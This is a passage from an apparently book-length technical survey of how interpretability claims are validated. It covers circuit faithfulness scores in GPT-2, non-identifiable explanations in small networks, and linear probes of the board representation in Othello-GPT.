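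Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods against the circuit implied by setting activations to zero, although the methods themselves replaced activations with those from other inputs. All three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues tested them against the circuit implied by replacing activations in that way, and all three recovered it exactly. They concluded that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

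### A benchmark for search methods

Automatic methods can produce a circuit of any size, so comparing them by one circuit each would be unfair. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, scores each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Its formula for faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. The benchmark then adds up the distance from 1 over all sizes k:

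distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

For the first score, lower is better. A second score, the area under f itself, is higher for circuits that perform the task well. Components like the negative name movers affect the two scores differently, because they make GPT-2 worse at the task but are part of how it works.

The benchmark also includes a model that its developers trained to use a known circuit for the indirect-object task, so they could check directly whether a method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

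| Search method | Distance, GPT-2 | Distance, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Ablate each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Estimate those effects from gradients, using averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| The same, using activations from another sentence | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| A more careful estimate, in several steps from one input to the other | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
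| A more careful estimate, in several steps between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Every method beats the random ranking on GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, so the distance reflects something about the circuits. But four methods with nearly equal distances on GPT-2 (0.02 or 0.03) have scores ranging from 0.28 to 0.81 on the known circuit. The method with the nominally best distance on GPT-2 did worse than random on the known circuit. This may be partly because the method was slow, so the team ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss connections that can substitute for each other.

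The two rows for simple gradient estimates again show the effect of the ablation method. Ablating with averages looks about ten times worse on GPT-2 but slightly better on the known circuit. The benchmark computes its distances by inserting activations from other sentences, which favours methods that search the same way. One small model with a known circuit is a limited basis for calibration, but it is enough to show that a good distance does not guarantee the right connections.

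*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several search methods and discarding components with unstable effects both worked well in a later competition on this benchmark.

### How precise the number is

Wang and colleagues reported 87% without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, explains how to calculate one. The researcher first states which sentences and which interventions the score is an average over. If the score always lies between 0 and 1, and the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with 95% confidence the true average is within

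√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

of the measured one. For 2,000 tests, that is 0.03. Researchers often look at results as they come in and stop when the number looks good, which makes this margin too narrow. A version that allows for such checking gives 0.07. Another, which takes advantage of how little the scores varied, gives about 0.005.

Asiaee applied these methods to indirect-object circuits of 3 to 13 heads, and all of them scored between 0.959 and 0.972. Three name movers can do as well as a circuit several times larger because this test runs in the opposite direction from the one Wang and colleagues used. It starts with a corrupted sentence and restores the chosen heads' activations from the original. In the original run, earlier heads have already determined which name to copy before the name movers act, so restoring the name movers' activations restores the answer. The score also counts anything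 above 1 as 1, which would hide the kind of overshoot that Miller and colleagues found.

Small samples are especially risky when researchers test many candidates. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored all 16,384 combinations of GPT-2's 14 most influential heads. Some combinations will pass a threshold by luck if they are all tested on the same few sentences. When the best combination's true score was just below the threshold, simply reading off the scores from 100 sentences led to false claims 38% of the time.

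An interval covers only this kind of error. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version of it while swapping some of their internal activations between images. The simplified version scored 0.990 when each activation had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 0.689, with a margin of 0.046, when the chance was 50%. Both scores are precise, and they differ because the interventions differ. Asiaee notes that an interval shows how well researchers have estimated a score, not whether the score captures the mechanism they care about.

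### The circuit, the ablation or the prompts

A faithfulness score depends on the circuit, the ablation and the set of prompts, and researchers have varied each of them.

Replacing a circuit with a random one changes the score a great deal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit scored better than all 100 of its random sets. This is a null control, but an easy one to pass, because most random sets will break the model. Asiaee's results show that the difference in score between plausible circuits can be tiny.

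Changing only the ablation can move the score by a third. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, retested the 26 heads and also checked how often the circuit chose the same name as GPT-2, separately for sentences that GPT-2 got right and wrong:

| Replacement | Faithfulness | Same choice when GPT-2 is right | Same choice when GPT-2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
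| Activations from another sentence | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants learned to keep the output close to GPT-2's | 0.906 | 100% | 10.0% |

(Their formula subtracts the score of the fully ablated model, so 0.956 is not directly comparable with the original 87%.)

The score also depends on the prompts. Miller and colleagues found higher scores for sentences that mention the subject first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John …") than for those that mention the indirect object first. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for circuits found automatically. A circuit found on indirect-object-first sentences scored −0.12 on indirect-object-first sentences and 0.20 on subject-first ones. A circuit found on subject-first sentences scored −0.25 and 0.12, respectively. Changing the test sentences therefore affected the score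 more than changing the sentences used to find the circuit.

The last column of Zhang and colleagues' results shows a larger dependence on prompts. GPT-2 made only 225 errors in one set of 26,000 sentences, so whether a circuit reproduces those errors barely affects an average over the whole set. With averages as the replacement, the 26 heads usually gave the right name where GPT-2 gave the wrong one. The 40.6% in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because there are only two names to choose from and a circuit that makes more mistakes of its own will match more of GPT-2's by chance.

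Zhang and colleagues then made 63 additions to the circuit, each a head at a particular position. On new sentences, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of GPT-2's errors, up from 14.2%, and its agreement with GPT-2 on the other sentences fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding similar heads at random did not work as well. So the original circuit explains how GPT-2 finds the right name much better than it explains how GPT-2 chooses between the names, and the usual score did not show this difference.

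### Strong and weak points of the claim

A website called Mechanistic Validity assesses claims about circuits against explicit criteria, grouped under five kinds of validity. Its *Case Study* rates the indirect-object circuit as "causally suggestive", one step short of a supported mechanism. Neither page names an author or an institution, and the assessment contains mistakes. It misreports the 87% that the circuit retains as an 87% drop from ablating the circuit, which is a different experiment. It also attributes a score "below 50%" to Miller and colleagues that does not appear in their text. The assessment is useful as a checklist, but its entries need checking against the original papers.

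The assessment's strongest entries are well supported. The proposed algorithm is specific, it explains why each type of head is needed, and the weights of the name movers show that they copy names, as their label implies. Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure, which the assessment does not mention. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 chose the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result could still have contradicted the proposed algorithm.

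The largest gap is in discriminant evidence. According to the assessment, nobody has ablated these heads and checked whether GPT-2 can still do other things, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. If ablation harms those abilities equally, the 26 heads may be involved in processing sentences generally. Other sets of heads also score about as well, according to the same assessment.

Researchers have begun to fill some of the other gaps it lists. One is the lack of ablations at intermediate strengths. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes an experiment that ablates two of the name movers at seven strengths. Another gap is whether the circuit exists in other models. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, where some of the heads that directly affect the output do not attend to the two names. A study by He and colleagues compared ten training runs of another language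 model that differed only in their random seed. In one run a single head was enough to carry the answer to a task, and in another it took five, although both runs were about equally accurate. Even a perfectly validated circuit may therefore describe only one trained network, not every network with the same architecture.

### A score relative to an intervention

The score's dependence on the ablation method is less damaging if, as Miller and colleagues hold, different methods suit different questions. A researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name next can replace activations with zeros, while one who only wants to know how it picks the name can replace them with averages. If each score is reported with its procedure, the two conflict no more than Bridgman's two lengths for a moving streetcar.

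*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) uses the term "reconstruction circuit" for a circuit that depends on the two activation states chosen for the comparison. The term is meant to avoid implying that the model naturally forms the behaviour in the same way. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how much an effect changes with the replacement, without assuming that one circuit will fit every replacement.

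Such comparisons also show which findings do not depend on the replacement used in the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests ways of finding GPT-2's backup name movers under four kinds of replacement. Ablating heads one at a time ranked the backups poorly, scoring between 0.603 and 0.753, where guessing would score 0.5. A method designed to find backups by ablating heads together scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four. In language models trained on proteins, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) finds that the choice of replacement affected the size of a circuit more than the mechanism it contained.

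This defence is convincing for choices that change the question, but not every choice does. Calculating a percentage for each sentence before averaging, or computing the replacement averages from more sentences, also changed the score, though neither is meant to ask something new about GPT-2. The defence also protects only the narrow claim that GPT-2 keeps 87% of its preference for the right name when the 26 heads are left intact and the others are set to their averages over three-name sentences. That is a fact about GPT-2 that another laboratory can check. The claim that these heads are how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects needs the other evidence too, and the circuit's failure to reproduce most of GPT-2's errors counts against that claim.

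## Small networks searched exhaustively: many explanations that pass the same tests

GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Even if it had kept all of that preference, other circuits might have done equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if ideal data would determine its value. If we can observe only that two numbers add up to 10, they could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6, and we could not work out which by observing the sum again. In interpretability, an explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the criteria in use rule out every other candidate. Testing a circuit on more sentences narrows the margin of error around its score but does not rule out a different circuit with the same score.

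Nobody can list all the rivals in a large model. In very small networks, researchers can list the candidates and count how many pass.

### Two pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a tiny network whose two components do the same job, like the pair A and B in earlier examples. The network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, copies it to both components, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1:

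A = X,  B = X,  Y = A OR B

The output therefore always equals X. The four candidate circuits contain neither component, A alone, B alone, or both. To test a circuit, a researcher sets everything outside it to 0. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong when X is 1. The circuit {A} outputs A OR 0, which equals X, so it matches the network on every input. So do {B} and {A, B}.

Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no other preference that treats them alike can break the tie.

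Interventions on single components do settle which explanation is correct. If the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1. The circuit {B} leaves out A, which implies that changing A makes no difference, so under {B} the output should be 0.

| Test | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
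| X = 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} is right in every row. The preference for small circuits had ruled out the one circuit that passes the stricter test.

### Every explanation of an XOR network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger search on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They had trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify which simpler logic gates the network uses as intermediate steps and which neurons compute them. They tried both main strategies for finding such explanations.

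In the strategy that Méloux and colleagues call "where then what", a researcher finds a circuit and then interprets its parts. The team ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that fit each neuron's activations. Several gates can fit the same neuron. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.3 as a 1, but AND if we put the cut-off at 0.7. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

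In the "what then where" strategy, a researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate results. One algorithm for XOR computes OR and AND, then outputs 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. On the input (1, 1), both are 1 and the output is 0. If we replace the AND result with its value for the input (0, 0), which is 0, the output becomes 1. If some neurons hold the AND result, copying their activations from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1) should also change the network's output from 0 to 1. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

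Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms with this strategy, and both fitted perfectly. Together they had 159 perfect mappings onto the network's neurons, not counting mappings that others already included. Forcing A to 1 in the two-pathway network was also an interchange intervention, because A is 1 when X is 1, but it left one explanation rather than 159.

Several explanations of one network can all be true, as when one describes its neurons and another describes its overall strategy. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the explanations they counted were incompatible in this sense.

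Some of the differences are slight, however. The paper lists 24 interpretations for one circuit in another XOR network, and the first two differ only in the gate they assign to the output neuron. If R and S are the values this neuron receives, the gate is "not R" in one interpretation and "S and not R" in the other. These gates give different outputs only when R and S are both 0, which doesn't happen for any of the four possible inputs. The totals therefore overstate how many substantially different interpretations fit the network. Other interpretations on the list differ in more basic ways, such as whether a first-layer neuron detects "not both" or "neither".

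As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

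### When any algorithm fits

The XOR search assigned each variable of an algorithm to a group of neurons. A researcher can also use a reversible function to convert a layer's activations into a new description, swap part of it, and convert back. If the function is a rotation, the variables can lie along any directions in activation space. If the function is a neural network, it can decode variables arranged in much more complicated ways.

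Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any algorithm for a task perfectly matches almost any network that performs the task, if there is no limit on the function that maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network is large enough to lay out the algorithm's steps in order. It also assumes that every layer gives different inputs different activations and, for each possible output, has an activation that leads to it.

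Under these assumptions, an unlimited function can recover the network's exact input from the activations. It can then carry out the algorithm itself, including any swap, and write back an activation that makes the network give the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues showed that functions they could train in practice come close to this. They used a simple algorithm for indirect-object sentences, with one intermediate variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible enough function, the algorithm matched language models with random weights on 100% of swaps, even though those models cannot do the task, so the method failed this null control. Testing on names that the function had not seen in training helped expose the problem, because the match broke down.

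Allowing only linear functions avoids the trivial matches, but it adds the assumption that networks encode information linearly. In the picture network, a red cube gives the activations (1, 1) and a blue egg gives (−1, −1). Multiplying the two activations gives 1 for both, and −1 for red eggs and blue cubes. A researcher who allows multiplication can therefore find a variable for "red cube or blue egg" in this layer, while one who allows only weighted sums cannot. Excluding such an odd variable seems sensible here, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks do encode information nonlinearly. If a linear search fails, the network may lack the variable or may encode it nonlinearly.

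De Luc faced a similar choice when he assumed that water takes up heat evenly. If he had been free to choose any curve relating volume to temperature, he could have made any liquid agree with his mixtures. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether there is reason to expect linear encoding. They found that, during training, linear matches followed a language model's ability more closely than flexible ones did. They were inclined to treat this as evidence for linear encoding, but could not justify the intuition formally.

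### Rival circuits in language models

XOR has only four inputs, so it is an easy test to pass. Language models face far more varied inputs, which might leave fewer rival explanations. Researchers could easily overlook any that remain because standard search methods cannot return more than one circuit, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative circuits by penalising the reuse of connections from one already found. For GPT-2's indirect-object task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The researchers conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to produce the behaviour.

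Unlike A and B, these circuits are not spare copies of each other. When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit and kept the rest of the model, including more than 90% of the other circuit, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The search favours circuits whose removal breaks the task. Each circuit can do the task alone, but that does not show that GPT-2 normally does it that way.

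In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found something closer to the two pathways in three small language models. One question asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The models answered "Scar", but switched to "Simba" when Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about who the main character is. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and did the same for other two-step questions. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. This happened mostly when the model had a weak preference for its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for "weak" after seeing some of the data.

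Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about how GPT-2 performs the indirect-object task. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the ablation, the score and the prompts, and took every option from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the layers that matter most and how widely the behaviour is spread across the model.

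Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next, at 28.5%, to late layers. The score was the most influential of the seven choices, but holding it constant reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. Differences in circuit size mattered more. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only the layers they pointed to, the disagreement fell to 27.1%.

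The disagreement matters more because these circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* presents evidence that circuits with different connections can be equivalent in function, but Mahale did not find this when comparing which sentences each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, about as often as unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

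The circuits also varied in quality. About a third had only ten connections, and circuits that small chose the right name barely more than half the time. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that defensible analyses can yield conflicting, and often poor, circuits than it does that GPT-2 has many equally good explanations. It also covers only one model and one task.

Coarser circuits seem more stable. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models and found that circuits made of whole attention heads and whole blocks of neurons were highly consistent. But ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a given task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit, because the circuits shared most of their components. Psychologists would say the coarse circuits were reliable but lacked discriminant evidence.

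### Responses to the problem

One response is to use richer interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that pass perfectly. In the two-pathway network, forcing each component to 1 was enough, but we knew where the pathways were. In a large network, a redundant pathway may matter only in some contexts, and finding interventions that separate the pathways is an open problem. The tests that distinguish the explanations also put the network in states it never reaches by itself. A and B are always equal in normal use, so {A} and {A, B} differ only in what they imply would happen if something made A and B unequal.

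Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose stricter conditions for a valid interpretation. They treat it as a program whose steps correspond to stages of the network. One function translates activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. Four axioms must then hold on all but a small fraction ε of inputs:

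| | Symbols match the network's activations | Network's output stays the same after substitution |
|---|---|---|
| All steps up to a given point | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |
| One step alone | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |

Checking each step separately is not enough because errors can add up. Ten steps that are each wrong on 2% of inputs could together be wrong on as many as 20%. The axioms also rule out a program whose intermediate steps do not match the network's, even if its answers are right.

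The four axioms do not distinguish between the two pathways, however. One possible explanation is a program that sets a = X and then outputs a. To translate activations into symbols, we read A and ignore B. To translate back, we set A to a and B to 0. The symbol a always equals A, and the program's output always equals Y. If we replace the network's first step with the program's, the network computes a OR 0, which is still X. All four axioms hold on every input, as they also do for a program based on B. Palumbo and colleagues think their axioms are necessary but may not be sufficient, and this example shows that they are not sufficient to single out one explanation.

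Another option is to accept a set of explanations. For the two-pathway network, it would be accurate to report that either pathway is enough on the original test and that three circuits pass. This is still informative because it rules out the empty circuit. A list of 45,543 interpretations is less useful unless someone can describe what they have in common.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to compare explanations without writing them out. It counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, the method makes variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then checks whether each model's activations are as similar to the other model's variants as to its own. Sun and Toneva tested it on networks hand-coded with six algorithms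 for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The average score was 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list but 0.01 between those and the two that count, so the method could detect a broad difference in strategy.

In the two-pathway network, {A} and {B} both copy the input, so this approach can show what the network computes but not where the copying happens. Sun and Toneva's method also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and ablating A and B one at a time would wrongly place both outside it. The method compares activations through linear functions, so it relies on the assumption about encoding that Sutter and colleagues questioned.

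The remaining option is to choose between explanations by purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the best explanation can be determined objectively once researchers specify which questions it should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Researchers could still choose questions that favour the explanation they already prefer, so the paper recommends that they report the choice.

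Suppose an output of 1 in the two-pathway network is a behaviour that a developer wants to prevent. If the developer ablates only A because {A} was a perfectly faithful circuit, the behaviour will continue through B, so {A, B} is the right explanation for preventing the behaviour. If the developer only wants a warning when the behaviour is about to occur, monitoring either A or B is enough as long as the two components stay equal.

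## Othello-GPT: a board representation found by changing the question

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then flip to that colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, with the sole task of predicting a legal next move. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, and they wanted to know whether it represented the board to make its predictions.

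An Othello board is a much better-defined target than a "feature" in a chatbot, because anyone who knows the rules can work out from the moves where every disc is. Even so, researchers first looked for the model's board representation using labels that made it seem more complicated than it was.

### Black and white

Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top choice was then illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it and trained the model again, its error rate was still only 0.02% on games that were not in its training data.

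For each square, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, was wrong 20.4% of the time at the best layer, not much better than the 26.7% error rate of a linear probe on a network with random weights. A non-linear probe, a small network with a hidden layer, was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with 25.4% on the random network. They concluded that the model represented the board, but that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

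Starting from a real game, the researchers then adjusted the model's activations step by step until the non-linear probe decoded a board with one disc's colour changed. They then checked which moves the model predicted. If the edited board had eight legal moves, they took the model's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the model's original predictions were scored against the edited board. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

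### Mine and yours

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same model with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe did better than the non-linear one had done with black and white:

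| Probe | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | – | 0.4% |

A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let s be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let p be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The disc's colour c, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

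c = s × p

If the network stores s and p along separate directions, a linear probe can find s but not c, just as it could not find "red cube or blue egg" in the picture network. A non-linear probe can find c by multiplying s and p. About 47% of squares are empty on average, so a linear probe that identified every empty square and classified the colour of the rest at chance would be right about 0.47 + 0.53/2, or 74%, of the time. This is close to the 75% accuracy that Nanda and colleagues measured for black and white.

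The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the current player's by adding the "mine" direction for that square at each layer. The model then averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which Li and colleagues had not tried. After that edit, the model averaged 0.02 errors.

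### Discovery, or labels that happen to fit

The revision resembles Chang's epistemic iteration. The black and white labels were imperfect, but the non-linear probe trained on them recovered enough of the board state to justify looking further. The better labels then made that probe unnecessary.

A sceptic could reply that researchers who try enough labels will eventually find some that a linear probe can predict. Nanda and colleagues warned of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, and doubted that there is always a fact about which label is natural. They imagined a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. We could call it a non-linear representation of distance or, since Newton's law of gravity uses squared distance, a linear representation of that quantity.

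In this case the evidence favours discovery. The new labels came from the rules of the game and worked with a simpler probe, unlike the unrestricted maps that can match almost any algorithm to almost any network. The labels also imply that adding the same direction should make a disc count as black on black's turn and as white on white's. This could have been false, but the successful edits are consistent with it. Nanda and colleagues also observed, without a probe, that some of the model's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

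Later work has mostly supported these results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout, with similar features. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a linear representation of the board appears even in models with one layer and one attention head.

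Researchers are still revising the concept, too. Separate linear probes treat "mine on D3" and "mine on E3" as unrelated labels. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats the square and the owner of the disc as distinct parts of the representation. So "mine" and "yours" may not be the final description, although they are better than "black" and "white".

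### What a probe score leaves open

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the non-linear probes on Othello-GPT might be doing part of the computation themselves. Like an unrestricted map, a sufficiently powerful probe could predict the board well by reading the moves from the activations and applying the rules itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the representation. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can do this only by memorising words. They defined

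selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A non-linear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The non-linear probe's 0.1-point advantage on the real task may therefore come from its greater ability to memorise.

Selectivity depends on the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make a poor comparison with language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best probe for that task just memorises each word's label. More recent work designs the control to test for a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which steps in a model's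 written reasoning contain activations that will help it answer directly. Earlier steps help more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a step's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among steps at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control.

The random network is a useful control because its activations preserve some information about the moves. A non-linear probe could not recover the board from them, so the probe on the trained model is unlikely to have computed the board from the moves entirely by itself. However, training might have arranged the move information in a way that made the rest of the calculation easy for the probe.

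Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks instead how much of the board someone could predict without accounting for flips. Knowing only which player placed each disc is enough to get 80% of the squares right as black, white or empty. Garg calls this the floor and measures how much of the distance from the floor to the best possible score a probe covers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, so U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30, and its accuracy is no evidence that the model keeps track of flips. The linear probe for mine and yours scored 99% against a floor of 81%, which gives U = 0.92 when calculated from the unrounded figures. A linear probe can therefore recover the effect of flips from the model's activations.

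None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information. Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on about 110,000 championship games. Their best non-linear probe predicted the board from this model with an error rate of 9.4%, far lower than for a random network. Yet *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) finds that a model trained on real games usually treats two openings differently even when they lead to the same board. Replacing some of its moves with other legal ones also makes it break down. The model trained on random games passes both tests. A probe can therefore recover much of the board from a model that does not reliably use the board to choose its moves.

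### Information, use and error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for calling a pattern of activations a representation. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

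Othello-GPT clearly meets the information condition, given the 0.4% error rate and Garg's comparison with the floor.

The edits are good evidence that the board representation also meets the condition of use, because changing the represented board changes the legal moves that the model predicts. But the board does not explain all of the model's predictions. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the probes first got the whole board right with the layer where the model's predictions first became correct. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. The model may be using a shortcut late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Edits late in the game still worked, with 0.112 errors against 1.988 without them, so the model seems to combine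 the board with other methods. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) similarly describes a world model alongside "a variety of brittle heuristics".

The evidence for misrepresentation is weaker. After an edit, the activations indicate a false board, and the model predicts moves that would be legal on that board. This shows that a false state can cause the corresponding mistakes, but the researchers created that state. A better test would be to find unedited games in which the probe's output is wrong about a square, and check whether the model's illegal moves would be legal on the board the probe indicates. If they would not be, the error may be in the probe.

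Errors do occur in unedited games. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate near the end of games, but they could not tell whether the model had failed to compute the board or did not need to. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the probability of an illegal move rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. Cao and colleagues could detect illegal moves from the activations, but left the causal question to later work.

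Philosophers disagree about whether the third condition is necessary. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain a system's failures, as representation explains its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions much like the first two and drops the third. The third condition is useful for validation even if it doesn't belong in the definition. If a label can never be wrong about the board, we can't distinguish a state that represents the board from one that merely accompanies the right answer.

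Ordinary Othello also makes it hard to tell whether a model represents the board or only the moves, because the moves determine the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) changes the rules so that the same moves lead to different boards, which lets researchers compare the two kinds of representation.

### Truth or belief

Researchers use probes in much the same way to look for truth in language models. They give a model statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and train a probe to separate the true ones from the false. If the probe measured what the model believes, it could help detect lying.

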